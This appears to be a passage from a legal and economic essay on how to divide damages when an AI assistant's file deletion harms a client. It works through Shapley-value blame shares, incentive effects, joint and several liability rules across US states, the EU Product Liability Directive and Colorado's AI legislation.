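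Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to calculate blame instead of leaving it to a judge. They start from an earlier formula for one person. It takes how much more likely the person thought the bad outcome was under the chosen action than under an alternative, and discounts this by the extra cost of the alternative:

$$\text{blame}=\max(0,\;p-p')\times\frac{N-\max(0,\;c'-c)}{N}$$

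*p* and *c* are the probability and cost for the chosen action, and *p′* and *c′* are those for the alternative. *N* sets how much cost matters. The person's blame is the highest score over all the alternatives. If P thought that leaving out the confirmation step raised the chance of a loss by 30 percentage points, the step cost $2,000 and *N* was $10,000, P's blame would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

This formula assigns too little blame when a group causes harm. In one of the paper's examples, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so they all overfish and the fish die out, yet each fisherman's blame score is near zero.

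Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the fishermen could have done together, such as installing sensors or fining anyone who overfished. The group is very much to blame if that would have been cheap and effective, but hardly to blame at all if no two of them speak the same language. Scoring every possible group this way gives a table like the harm table, with blame in place of dollars, and the Shapley value then divides the blame among the fishermen.

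In a second example, a committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also thought members could make everyone more likely to vote yes by applying social pressure, at some personal sacrifice.

| Member's situation | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; changing her own vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
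| Voted no; changing her own vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Voted no at a cost of 2,000, but thought pressure less effective | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The third member is slightly more to blame than the first, even though her group is less to blame, because her own vote mattered more when pressure was unlikely to work. The member who voted yes still gets a little blame for not pressing the others. By the same logic, D could deserve some blame for failing to persuade P to add a confirmation step, even if D's model were faultless.

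These scores would make poor weights for the Shapley value, because they already include each member's contribution to the outcome. They also don't add up to the total damages, because each row uses one member's beliefs. If D, P and U believed different things, their three scores would have no common total. Friedenberg and Halpern also say that they leave out how far each person departed from legal norms, which is much of what a court means by fault.

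Their formula works with any set of beliefs, including those a person ought to have had. They give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) make this kind of standard central in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider an AI that decides alone when it is confident and flags a case for a person when it isn't. For each mistake, they ask whether a person working without the AI would have made it too.

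| Would a person alone have made the same mistake? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| No | Either | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The middle row is the controversial one. Suppose the assistant deleted a file without asking U, and U would have said yes anyway. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because a trustworthy AI should always consider whether human help might prevent a mistake. That is a sensible standard for judging conduct, but using it to divide money would break the null player axiom, since the failure to ask added nothing to the loss.

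They also object that the Shapley value gives more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. This objection is fair when the baseline is a party's absence, but it is much weaker against Table 1, where a party that does most of the work, and does it carefully, gets no blame.

Judging parties by what they should have known also avoids rewarding ignorance. If D's weight is 2 when it knows about the flaw and 1 when it doesn't, a test that reveals the flaw adds $10,000 to D's bill unless D then fixes it, so D might prefer not to test. Giving careless ignorance the same weight as knowledge removes that incentive, but it also treats a lazy developer like a reckless one.

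### Does the division make parties careful?

Economists mostly judge a liability rule by what it leads people to do before an accident. Lando and Schweizer give an example with two firms that can each pollute a river. One polluter kills 70 fish, and two together kill 100. Each fish is worth $1 and each firm can avoid polluting for $49, so it is best if neither pollutes.

Under the but-for test, each firm owes only for the harm its own pollution added. If both pollute, each owes $30, which is less than the $49 that prevention would cost, so neither has a reason to stop. Under the Shapley value, each would owe $50, the average of $70 and $30, so both stop. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the but-for test always allows a good outcome, since a firm that expects the other to be careful would owe the full $70 if it polluted. Lando and Schweizer add that the test can also allow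 a bad outcome, such as both firms polluting here.

Their general result covers any negligence rule under which careful parties owe nothing and careless parties together cover the whole extra loss. Suppose the parties have settled into conduct that none of them would gain by changing alone. Each could switch to due care and owe nothing, so none spends more on care and damages than due care would cost it. Summed over all parties, the cost of care plus the loss is therefore no higher than if everyone took due care. If the law has set due care at the level that minimizes this total, the parties' conduct must also minimize it.

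The proof works for any division of the damages among the careless parties, including an equal split or Shapley shares weighted by fault. So the result is no reason to prefer the Shapley value to other ways of dividing the full loss, but it does mean courts can often weigh fault without undermining incentives.

Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test partly because of its axioms and partly because it handles mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient lives but gets sicker for lack of treatment. Under the NESS test, only the nurse is to blame, even though the nurse's mistake saved the patient's life. If death counts as a harm of 10 and the worsened illness as a harm of 1, the Shapley value is 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse, so the doctor pays for the worsened illness and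 the nurse pays nothing.

### The conditions behind the result

The condition about due care is more demanding than it looks. Suppose it would have cost D $40,000 to fix the model, P $48,000 to add the confirmation step, and U $10,000 to sort out which files were old. In Table 1, the confirmation step prevents the whole loss by itself, so the cheapest plan is for P to add it and for D and U to do nothing. An efficient standard would require care only from P, who would add the step because leaving it out would cost P $90,000.

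Now suppose the court expects care from all three and divides the loss by the Shapley value. U takes care, because it costs $10,000 and U's share of the loss would be $15,000. With U careful, D and P would owe $30,000 each for the recent records, which is less than either would have to spend on prevention. Neither prevents the loss, so the total cost is $70,000 instead of $48,000. The Shapley value gave good incentives in the first case, and changing only the standard of care made them bad.

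In practice, people click through confirmation prompts, so it may be worth having both the prompt and a better model. In that case D would also have a duty. But a court can't tell whether both are worthwhile without comparing the costs of the precautions, and the harm table doesn't list those costs.

Strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence when several parties share a loss. Suppose D, P and U each owe a third of any loss, however careful they were. P's $48,000 step would reduce losses by $90,000 but P's share by only $30,000, so P won't take it. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz found that negligence rules with well-chosen standards can lead several solvent firms to take the right amount of care, while strict liability with shared damages generally does not.

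They studied two versions of joint liability for the cleanup of toxic waste. Lando and Schweizer explain both with an example in which the harm in dollars is the square of total emissions. Each of two firms is allowed to emit 10 units, but one emits 15 and the other 25, so the harm is $1,600 instead of $400. Under "full liability" the victim can claim the whole $1,600 from the careless firms, and under "partial liability" only the extra $1,200. The Shapley value would assign $300 of the $1,200 to the firm that emitted 15 units and $900 to the other.

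Lando and Schweizer also assume that everyone acts at the same time, but in AI, D usually ships a model before P decides what to build on it. Their result still holds if P's duty is the same whatever D has done. But a deployer who knows that a model overwrites files has a stronger duty to add a confirmation step than one who has good reason to trust the model. D's carelessness would then raise P's standard of care, and the proof would no longer apply. The analysis also ignores how much of an activity people choose to do. A careful developer owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, so it has little reason to consider whether a product is worth selling at all.

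### Developers whose care nobody can see

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a developer whose customers cannot see how much it invests in accuracy. A user, such as a doctor or engineer, asks the AI whether to go ahead with something risky and can pay to check the answer. If the user is liable for harm to others, they check exactly when it is worthwhile, but the developer invests nothing because customers won't pay extra for accuracy they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the user may stop checking.

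In one of their numerical examples, the project brings a gain of 4 but has a 30 percent chance of causing 20 in harm to others and 4 in damage to the person's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. Their formulas imply that a liable person would check a favorable answer if the AI's information were reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time. Below that range the person would drop the project, and above it they would go ahead without checking. If the developer were liable instead, the person would never check.

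So the best rule can change as the technology improves. Making the person liable can be better while checking matters, but making the developer liable is better once the AI is accurate enough that checking is a waste of effort. Shared liability gets part of both benefits, but each dollar of liability moved from the developer to the person gives the person more reason to check and the developer less reason to invest. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the person checked, but that leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer.

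Obidzinski and Oytana's *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024) looks at users who stop paying attention as an AI takes over more of the work. Whenever the AI can't cope, the user has to step in and may do harm. Stepping in takes effort, counted as 40. The last column is the total, including that effort.

| AI's autonomy | Chance the user must step in | Harm if so | Development cost | Total cost to society |
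|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

A quarter of users don't realize that their inattention causes harm, so they will pay less for the AI. If the maker sells to everyone and isn't liable, it earns 11 from the low-autonomy version and 7 from the high-autonomy one. If it is liable for all the harm, it loses 1 on the low-autonomy version and earns 1 from the high-autonomy one, so liability pushes it towards the high-autonomy version, which is the better product. But a liable maker can also raise the price and sell only to the users who understand the danger, and Obidzinski and Oytana calculate that it would then earn 2 from the high-autonomy version instead of 1.

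They don't give the figure for selling the low-autonomy version at a high price, which by the same method is 5.5. On these numbers, a fully liable maker would sell the worse product to three quarters of users, and the total cost would be 44.5, compared with 41 if the maker had no liability. The example works better as a warning about pricing than as an argument for maker liability. Their general model supports the more moderate claim that giving the maker a larger share of liability can raise investment but slow the spread of a useful technology.

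Obidzinski and Oytana also find that the maker should bear no liability if every user understands the danger and can choose how attentive to be. The apparent conflict with De Chiara and colleagues' finding comes from different assumptions about what buyers can see. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users observe the AI's autonomy before buying, so a maker can charge more for a safer product. When accuracy is public, De Chiara and colleagues similarly find that making the person liable gives the best outcome. The division of liability between D and P therefore depends heavily on whether P could have tested the model before building on it.

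### Agents that expect to be blamed

Software agents could factor future blame directly into their decisions. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), each agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty equal to a constant λ times its Shapley share of responsibility for a bad outcome. The paper gives a method for computing equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

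Its main example has two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. When braking, the first car fails to stop 20 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. They crash if neither stops. If neither brakes, the first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to nobody, because that is the chance of a crash even if both brake. The first car is more responsible because its brakes would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

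With λ set at 10, the paper reports an equilibrium in which one car brakes 42 percent of the time and the other 62.5 percent. But the crash formula used in that calculation gives no chance of a crash when neither car brakes, which contradicts the earlier figures. With the earlier figures and the same rewards, the first car always brakes and the second never does. Once the first car brakes, the second car's responsibility is only 0.08, so its penalty is 0.8, less than the 2 it gains by not braking.

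Raising λ above 24 would make the second car brake too, but that would cost 2 and reduce expected crash losses by only 0.32. Agents that care about responsibility can therefore reach an equilibrium in which they take the wrong amount of care. Somebody has to choose λ, and it should reflect how bad the crash would be.

### Fair shares or fewer accidents

Ferey and Dehez say they care more about dividing the damage fairly after it happens than about the incentives the division creates. The two aims conflict most clearly when the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply is not the one most at fault. With the costs above, an economist would make P pay the whole $90,000 and D nothing, even though D knowingly shipped a model that overwrites files. The economist can reply that this gets the confirmation step built, and that the next client would rather keep its records than have the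 blame divided fairly after losing them.

People who put fairness first can answer that courts are deciding who wronged this client, and that economic models have been wrong about what courts should do. Richard Wright, who did the most to develop the NESS test, made the second point about Shavell's theory. Under that theory, there was no need to hold either party liable when each had done enough to cause the harm alone, but courts often held both liable. Lando and Schweizer's river example suggests that the courts also had a good economic reason for doing so.

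Firms can also shift the cost by contract before anything goes wrong. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to adopt the product and commits the company to invest in avoiding infringement. D could make P a similar promise about lost files. But the client has no say in that contract and should not lose its claim against either firm because of it.

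A reasonable compromise is to consider the costs of precautions when setting each party's duty, and knowledge and recklessness when dividing the loss among those who breached their duties. Within the conditions of Lando and Schweizer's result, this sacrifices neither aim. It works less well for duties that are hard to check. A court can see whether P's assistant had a confirmation step, but it may never learn how much testing D chose to skip.

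## Who pays the victim: several liability, joint liability and contribution

Suppose the court sets the shares at $30,000 for D, $45,000 for P and $15,000 for U, and P then goes bankrupt without paying anything. The Shapley value does not determine who should bear P's $45,000, because it assumes that every party pays its share.

Under several liability, each defendant owes the client only its own share. D pays $30,000, U pays $15,000, and the client bears the rest. Under joint and several liability, the client can demand the full $90,000 from D. D can then recover $15,000 from U, but its $45,000 claim against P is worthless. Under reallocation, the court divides P's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their own shares. D's share is twice U's, so D pays another $30,000 and U another $15,000.

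| Rule, with P bankrupt | D pays ($ thousands) | U pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Joint and several liability | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Joint liability with reallocation | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Bankrupt firms often pay their creditors part of what they owe. If P paid ten cents on the dollar, the client would collect another $4,500 under several liability, but D would collect that amount under joint liability.

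The rules differ much less when everyone can pay, because contribution would reduce D's bill to $30,000. P and U would each owe D only their own shares, because joint liability normally protects the victim, not the other wrongdoers. So the Shapley value is mostly a way to split a bill among parties who can pay, while joint liability determines who bears the loss if one of them can't.

### How much of the loss is joint?

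D can owe the full $90,000 only if the court treats the deletion as one indivisible injury. If D can use its logs to divide the loss by cause, D and P are jointly liable only for the recent records, and P and U only for the old ones. With P bankrupt, D pays $60,000 and U pays $30,000. The client still recovers everything, but D pays $15,000 less than in the middle row of the table, which gives developers a good reason to keep logs.

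Reallocation gives the same figures here only by coincidence. Suppose D had gone bankrupt instead of P. If D's $30,000 were reallocated in proportion to P's and U's shares, P would owe $67,500 and U $22,500. But D's share was entirely for recent records, which U's wording did not affect. If the loss were divided by cause first, P would owe $75,000 and U would still owe $15,000, which are also the Shapley values with D left out of the table. A court that reallocates should therefore do so separately for each part of the loss.

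### Thresholds and the client's own fault

American states have never agreed on one rule. The American Law Institute lists five tracks: joint liability, several liability, joint liability with reallocation, joint liability only above some percentage of fault, and joint liability only for some kinds of damage. California uses the last, making defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

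A threshold protects parties with a small share of the fault. If a jury's percentages matched the Shapley shares, D would have 33 percent of the fault, P 50 percent and U 17 percent.

| State | Fault needed for joint liability | Who could owe all $90,000 | Client collects with P bankrupt ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 25% or more | D and P | 90 |
| Iowa | 50% or more | P | 45 |
| Texas | More than 50% | Nobody | 45 |
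| New Jersey | 60% or more | Nobody | 45 |

High thresholds for joint liability do little to help the client if the party most at fault is also the one most likely to go bankrupt. Under Iowa's 50 percent threshold, P is liable for everything, but P is the one with no money.

Thresholds also give companies an incentive to split. When D was two firms and both flaws were necessary, each developer owed $20,000, or 22 percent. Both shares would fall below the Illinois threshold, so if P were bankrupt, the client would collect $55,000 instead of $90,000.

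If a jury also assigned the client 20 percent of the fault for not keeping copies, the remaining $72,000 would split into $24,000 for D, $36,000 for P and $12,000 for U. With P bankrupt, the client would collect $36,000 under several liability and $72,000 under joint liability.

Under the American Law Institute's version of reallocation, a victim who was at fault also bears part of the missing share. P's $36,000 would add $16,000 to D's bill, $8,000 to U's and $12,000 to the client's loss, so the client would collect $60,000. This seems the fairest of the three results, since all the solvent parties were careless and each takes on some of P's share. Washington State is much harsher, because defendants there are generally jointly liable only if the victim was not at fault at all. Even a small lapse by the client could cost it P's whole share.

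### Settlements and absent parties

Suppose D settles with the client for $20,000 before trial, and the jury later puts D's share at $30,000. Some states subtract what D paid, so P and U together owe $70,000. Others subtract D's share, so P and U owe $60,000 and the client loses $10,000 by settling for less than D's share.

Subtracting the settling defendants' share of the fault can also leave a victim with more than it lost. In *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), the hook of a new crane broke while the crane was lifting the deck of an oil platform, causing $2.1 million in damage. Some of the defendants settled for $1 million, and the jury assigned 70 percent of the fault to the two that went to trial. The US Supreme Court let the crane's buyer keep the settlement and also collect 70 percent of the damage, a total of $2.47 million. This is reasonable, because under the same rule a victim bears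 the loss if it settles for too little.

A party that settles in good faith is usually safe from contribution claims, which encourages settlements but can be hard on the parties that haven't settled. If P is bankrupt and D has settled for $20,000, then in a state that has joint liability and subtracts only what D paid, U could owe the client $70,000 and would have nobody to claim contribution from.

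Some parties never come to court. D, for example, may be in a country where the client can't easily sue it. Under several liability, P and U then have a reason to blame D, because they don't have to pay for any share of the fault the jury assigns to D. Colorado lets defendants name absent parties like D as "nonparties at fault". The client may have to defend D's conduct to protect its damages, although it knows almost nothing about how D built the model. Under joint liability, P would pay the client and then have to pursue D abroad. P is better placed than the client to do that, because it has a contract with D and probably some of D's documentation.

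### A small share and a large purse

Joint liability conflicts with the Shapley value when the only party with money has a small share. Suppose U is a large accounting firm, D and P are bankrupt, and nobody can divide the loss by cause. U then owes the client $90,000, six times its Shapley share. This is outside the core because it is three times the $30,000 loss that U could have prevented by taking care. U can fairly object that it is paying for files it had nothing to do with.

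One way to limit this is to cap each party's joint liability at the most loss its carelessness could have added to any group. In Table 1 the caps are $60,000 for D, $90,000 for P and $30,000 for U. The cap also works for overdetermined harm. Rosaria's campfire would add the whole loss if Vincenzo's weren't burning, so she could still owe the full value of the lodge.

The cap does not help a party whose share is small only because many others share liability. The ninety firms, for example, each owe $1,000 for a loss that any one of them could have prevented. If one goes bankrupt, reallocation adds about $11 to each of the others' bills, which hardly anyone would call unfair. If 89 go bankrupt, the last one pays $90,000. Any rule that spares that firm makes the client, who did nothing wrong, bear the loss instead, though someone who cares only about proportion will still reject the result.

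### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU imposes joint liability for defective products. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a large enough update could bring an older AI model under the new rules.

Software, including AI systems, is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or over the internet. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

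The client in the office case would get nothing from the directive, because it protects only natural persons and covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. Suppose instead that U was a photographer, and the assistant deleted a private customer's family archive, which cost $90,000 to restore. P manufactured the assistant. D manufactured a component, and is also liable if the component was defective and made the assistant defective. The customer can then collect the full $90,000 from either firm.

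U's vague instruction does not reduce what D and P owe the customer, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's conduct. If the customer had typed the instruction, a court could reduce the award for the customer's own fault. National law decides how D and P split the compensation between themselves and whether they can claim any of it from U. A court that used a harm table to divide the compensation would have to compare a defective product with a sound one, instead of careless conduct with careful conduct.

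The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a firm that holds all the evidence. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If D refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume that the model was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. D and P can rebut any of these presumptions.

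Small software suppliers get some protection. If D was a small company when it supplied the model, and P agreed by contract not to seek recourse, P cannot pass the cost back to D. But the customer can still sue D directly, and if P is bankrupt, D pays everything despite the agreement. Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

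Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Directives do not directly bind private firms, so victims in a state that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

The directive does not cover discrimination, purely financial losses or damage to business records. Each country's own fault rules still govern those claims. The European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made some of them easier to prove, including claims against careless deployers, but the Commission said in early 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement.

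### The fight over joint liability in Colorado

Colorado chose differently, after a dispute that shows why companies care who pays first. Its first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

Law firms disagree about what that law did. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists joint and several liability as a feature. But the 2024 act has no such clause and no rule for dividing damages between developers and deployers. The firm may have been thinking of a bill from the August 2025 special session.

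An early draft of that bill from the Colorado General Assembly (2025) made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law resulting from the deployer's use of the system. It exempted developers who had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and could not have foreseen it. In *Coloradans announce AI Sunshine Act to protect communities from tech discrimination*, the ACLU of Colorado supported joint responsibility unless the developer could show that the deployer had misused the system.

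On Sunday, August 24, the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, replaced this with a tougher version. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* describes the amendment, which dropped the exception and made a developer jointly liable if any of three things was true:

- The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
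- The deployer used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate.
- The deployer's own data, chosen with independent judgment, had not materially altered the output.

Because meeting one condition was enough, a developer could be jointly liable even for a use it had never anticipated, if the deployer's data had not changed the result. The amendment also gave a right of contribution to whoever paid the damages, and required the court to set each side's percentage of fault.

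Rodriguez argued that a deployer accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system it bought. Business groups replied that a developer doesn't make its customers' hiring decisions and often can't see the data needed to tell whether a decision was unlawful. They also feared that employers would leave hiring decisions to software vendors. Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association, told a Senate committee, "Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability."

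Joint liability doesn't let the victim collect twice. Price's objection would be strongest if it did. If both companies could pay, contribution would leave each one paying only its own percentage. The amendment changed who has to pursue the other company, and who loses if that company has no money. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer at the governor's technology office, warned that the clause could make Colorado itself liable for misuse by its vendors.

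Rodriguez withdrew the amendment, but the wider deal fell apart on Monday, mainly over liability, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored the bill with Rodriguez, told the House that big technology companies "don't want to be responsible", The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, thought the proposed deal "fell short", according to the Kiowa County Press.

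Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, cites a count of about 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill. Only a delay survived in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which moved the start of the 2024 act from February to June 30, 2026. The legislature replaced the act before it took effect.

### What Colorado enacted

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, came from a working group that the governor set up in October 2025. In discrimination suits, it apportions liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A court may not use this rule to assign a share of fault to the victim unless existing law allows it.

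Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) concludes that the law "rules out" joint and several liability. Morrison Foerster (2026) and Dupree and Bates (2026), in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, read it as creating no joint liability beyond what existing law provides. The second reading is right because the clause makes an exception for joint liability that existing law permits, even though the section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability".

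That exception may not help many victims. Colorado has used several liability for most injuries to people and property since the 1980s, unless the defendants deliberately pursued a common plan. It is less clear whether the same rule covers discrimination claims.

Suppose a landlord uses a developer's screening system, which unlawfully rejects a tenant, and a court awards the tenant $90,000. The court assigns 40 percent of the fault to the developer and 60 percent to the landlord. If both can pay, the developer ends up paying $36,000 under the new law, as it would have under the 2025 amendment. If the landlord is bankrupt, the developer would have paid the full $90,000 under the amendment but pays $36,000 under the new law, unless some other rule makes it jointly liable.

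A developer owes nothing under the new section if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The developer can be liable if any one of these applies. A company that advertises its software for screening tenants therefore cannot avoid liability by prohibiting that use in the contract. The 2025 amendment would also have covered misuse that the developer could reasonably anticipate, but the new law does not. A developer that knows landlords often misuse its software may still owe nothing if it never encouraged them.

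This limit is hard to reconcile with dividing liability by relative fault. A developer pays according to how careless it was if the case falls just inside the limit, but pays nothing if the case falls just outside. In the office case, applying the limit would be like ignoring D's knowledge of the overwriting because D's manual didn't mention U's type of files.

The law also voids some indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Neither a developer nor a deployer can make the other pay for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The exception is for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose system the deployer used in an unintended way. Companies may still buy insurance against these claims. Hospitals and other health care bodies are exempt from most of the disclosure duties, but not from the liability section.

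*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed on November 20 that the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general is still working on the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months to comply and for a narrower presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision. The presumption also affects apportionment, because a developer pays nothing if its system had no material influence.

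### Contracts and insurance

Outside Colorado's discrimination cases, companies are mostly free to shift the cost among themselves by contract. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at the fees paid in the previous year. Suppose P is solvent after all and pays the client $90,000, but P's contract with D caps D's liability, including for contribution, at $12,000. The court finds D one-third responsible, a share of $30,000, but P can recover only $12,000 from D. P also recovers $15,000 from U, and so bears $63,000 instead of $45,000.

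The cap does not bind a client who sues D directly, but many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract. D would argue that deleted records are a purely financial loss, and the client would reply that its files were property.

Bargaining power strongly influences who indemnifies whom. A large model company may promise to cover its customers for copyright claims while requiring them to cover it for harm their products cause. If P had promised to cover D for such harm, D would have one more worthless claim once P went bankrupt. A careful developer would therefore ask to see P's insurance policy before relying on P's promise.

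Insurance could solve much of the bankruptcy problem. If P had a policy that covered the loss, its insurer would pay P's $45,000, and the choice between several and joint liability would matter much less. But ordinary business liability policies in the US usually exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property, so P would probably need a separate policy for professional errors in technology services.

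Insurance cover for AI-related claims is also becoming less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a far broader exclusion for other policies, which would remove cover for almost any claim arising from the use of AI. If such exclusions become normal, more deployers will be unable to pay damages, and victims' compensation will more often depend on whether developers are jointly liable.

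### Proposals in Congress

Federal law has no general rule for dividing AI damages. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about their models.

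Some senators from both parties want to go further than product liability. They call for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for strict liability. Strict liability would determine whether a developer owes anything, but Congress would still have to decide whether the developer must also pay a bankrupt customer's share.

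### Should a developer pay for a bankrupt deployer?

The simplest argument for joint liability is that somebody must bear P's share, and the client is the only one who did nothing wrong. D chose to do business with P, while the client had probably never heard of either company. D could have checked P's finances, asked for proof of insurance or charged more for the risk.

Joint liability also makes it cheaper to sue, because the client can bring a claim against one company and leave it to find the others. D knows who built on its model and what its contracts required, whereas the client might spend years finding out.

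Joint liability can also lead D to take more care. Suppose the costs are the same as in the previous section, but P has no money and so has little reason to add a confirmation step. Under several liability, D would owe only $30,000 for the recent records, so it would not spend $40,000 to fix its model. Under joint liability, D would pay $60,000, so it would fix the model. This is the better result because the fix costs less than the records it saves.

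But this works because D can prevent the loss by fixing its own product. D has much less control over the old records, which a confirmation step from P would have saved. A developer with 50,000 business customers cannot inspect all of their products. Under joint liability, it would probably raise its prices for everyone, so careful deployers would pay for careless ones, or it would refuse to supply small firms that might go bankrupt. Kahn also warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Joint liability could have the same effect, since a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to make the products itself.

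Opponents of joint liability are also partly right about deep pockets. If the client can collect everything from the richest defendant, its lawyers will look hard for any fault in that defendant, however small. Juries may also award more when they know who can pay. A small developer could be put out of business by one joint judgment for a large customer's mistakes, and the client would then collect little from it.

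A workable compromise would make commercial developers and deployers jointly liable only for the parts of a loss that their own carelessness helped to cause. It would reallocate any missing share among everyone else who helped to cause the same part. In the office case, D's share would be $60,000 and U's would be $30,000. If deployers in risky fields had to carry insurance, developers would seldom have to pay more than their own shares.

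Several liability suits developers of free models better than joint liability, because they have no contract with P, cannot see what P builds and earn no revenue to cover P's share. They would still pay for their own careless testing or missing warnings, but not for P's share if P went bankrupt. A company that gives away a model to sell hosting or support for it has a much weaker claim to that protection, because it can raise its prices to cover the risk.

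## The share of blame that falls on the model

The worked example has so far left out M, the model that ran the deletion. Like the other parties, M needs a baseline, and the natural one is a careful human assistant, who would have asked before overwriting anything and checked which files U counted as old. This standard is higher than D's, because in Table 1 a careful developer's model would have spared the recent files but still deleted the old ones on U's instruction.

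Losing the recent records then took failures by D, M and P, who bear $20,000 each. Losing the old ones took failures by M, P and U, who bear $10,000 each. In total, M's share is $30,000, D's is $20,000, P's is $30,000 and U's is $10,000.

M has no money, so the client will be $30,000 short unless somebody else takes over M's share.

| Who takes over M's share | D pays ($ thousands) | P pays | U pays |
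|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| P | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| U | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| All three equally | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| All three in proportion to their own shares | 30 | 45 | 15 |

The last row matches the shares from before M joined, but only because M was one of three contributors to each batch. If one batch had needed two careless parties and the other had needed three, rescaling would have given different figures. A court that wants to ignore the model should remove it from the harm table rather than rescale the shares afterwards.

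Giving the whole share to U is the hardest option to defend, because U would pay $40,000 when U could have saved only $30,000 by taking care.

The choice also affects who is jointly liable. If M's share were added to D's, D would have 56 percent of the fault, which is enough to make D liable to the client for the full $90,000 in Iowa and Texas as well as Illinois.

### Product, employee or tool

If the model is a product, its maker pays for its defects. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, quote a 1944 opinion by Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. They add that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, though the EU's new directive imposes it.

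Product liability requires a defect. Overwriting recent files probably is one, but deleting the old files probably isn't, since a careful developer's model would have done the same. D would then take over only M's $20,000 for the recent records and pay $40,000 in all, the same amount it paid when a court counted it as twice as blameworthy as P. So passing a model's share to its maker has the same effect as doubling the maker's weight, even though nobody has found the maker doubly at fault.

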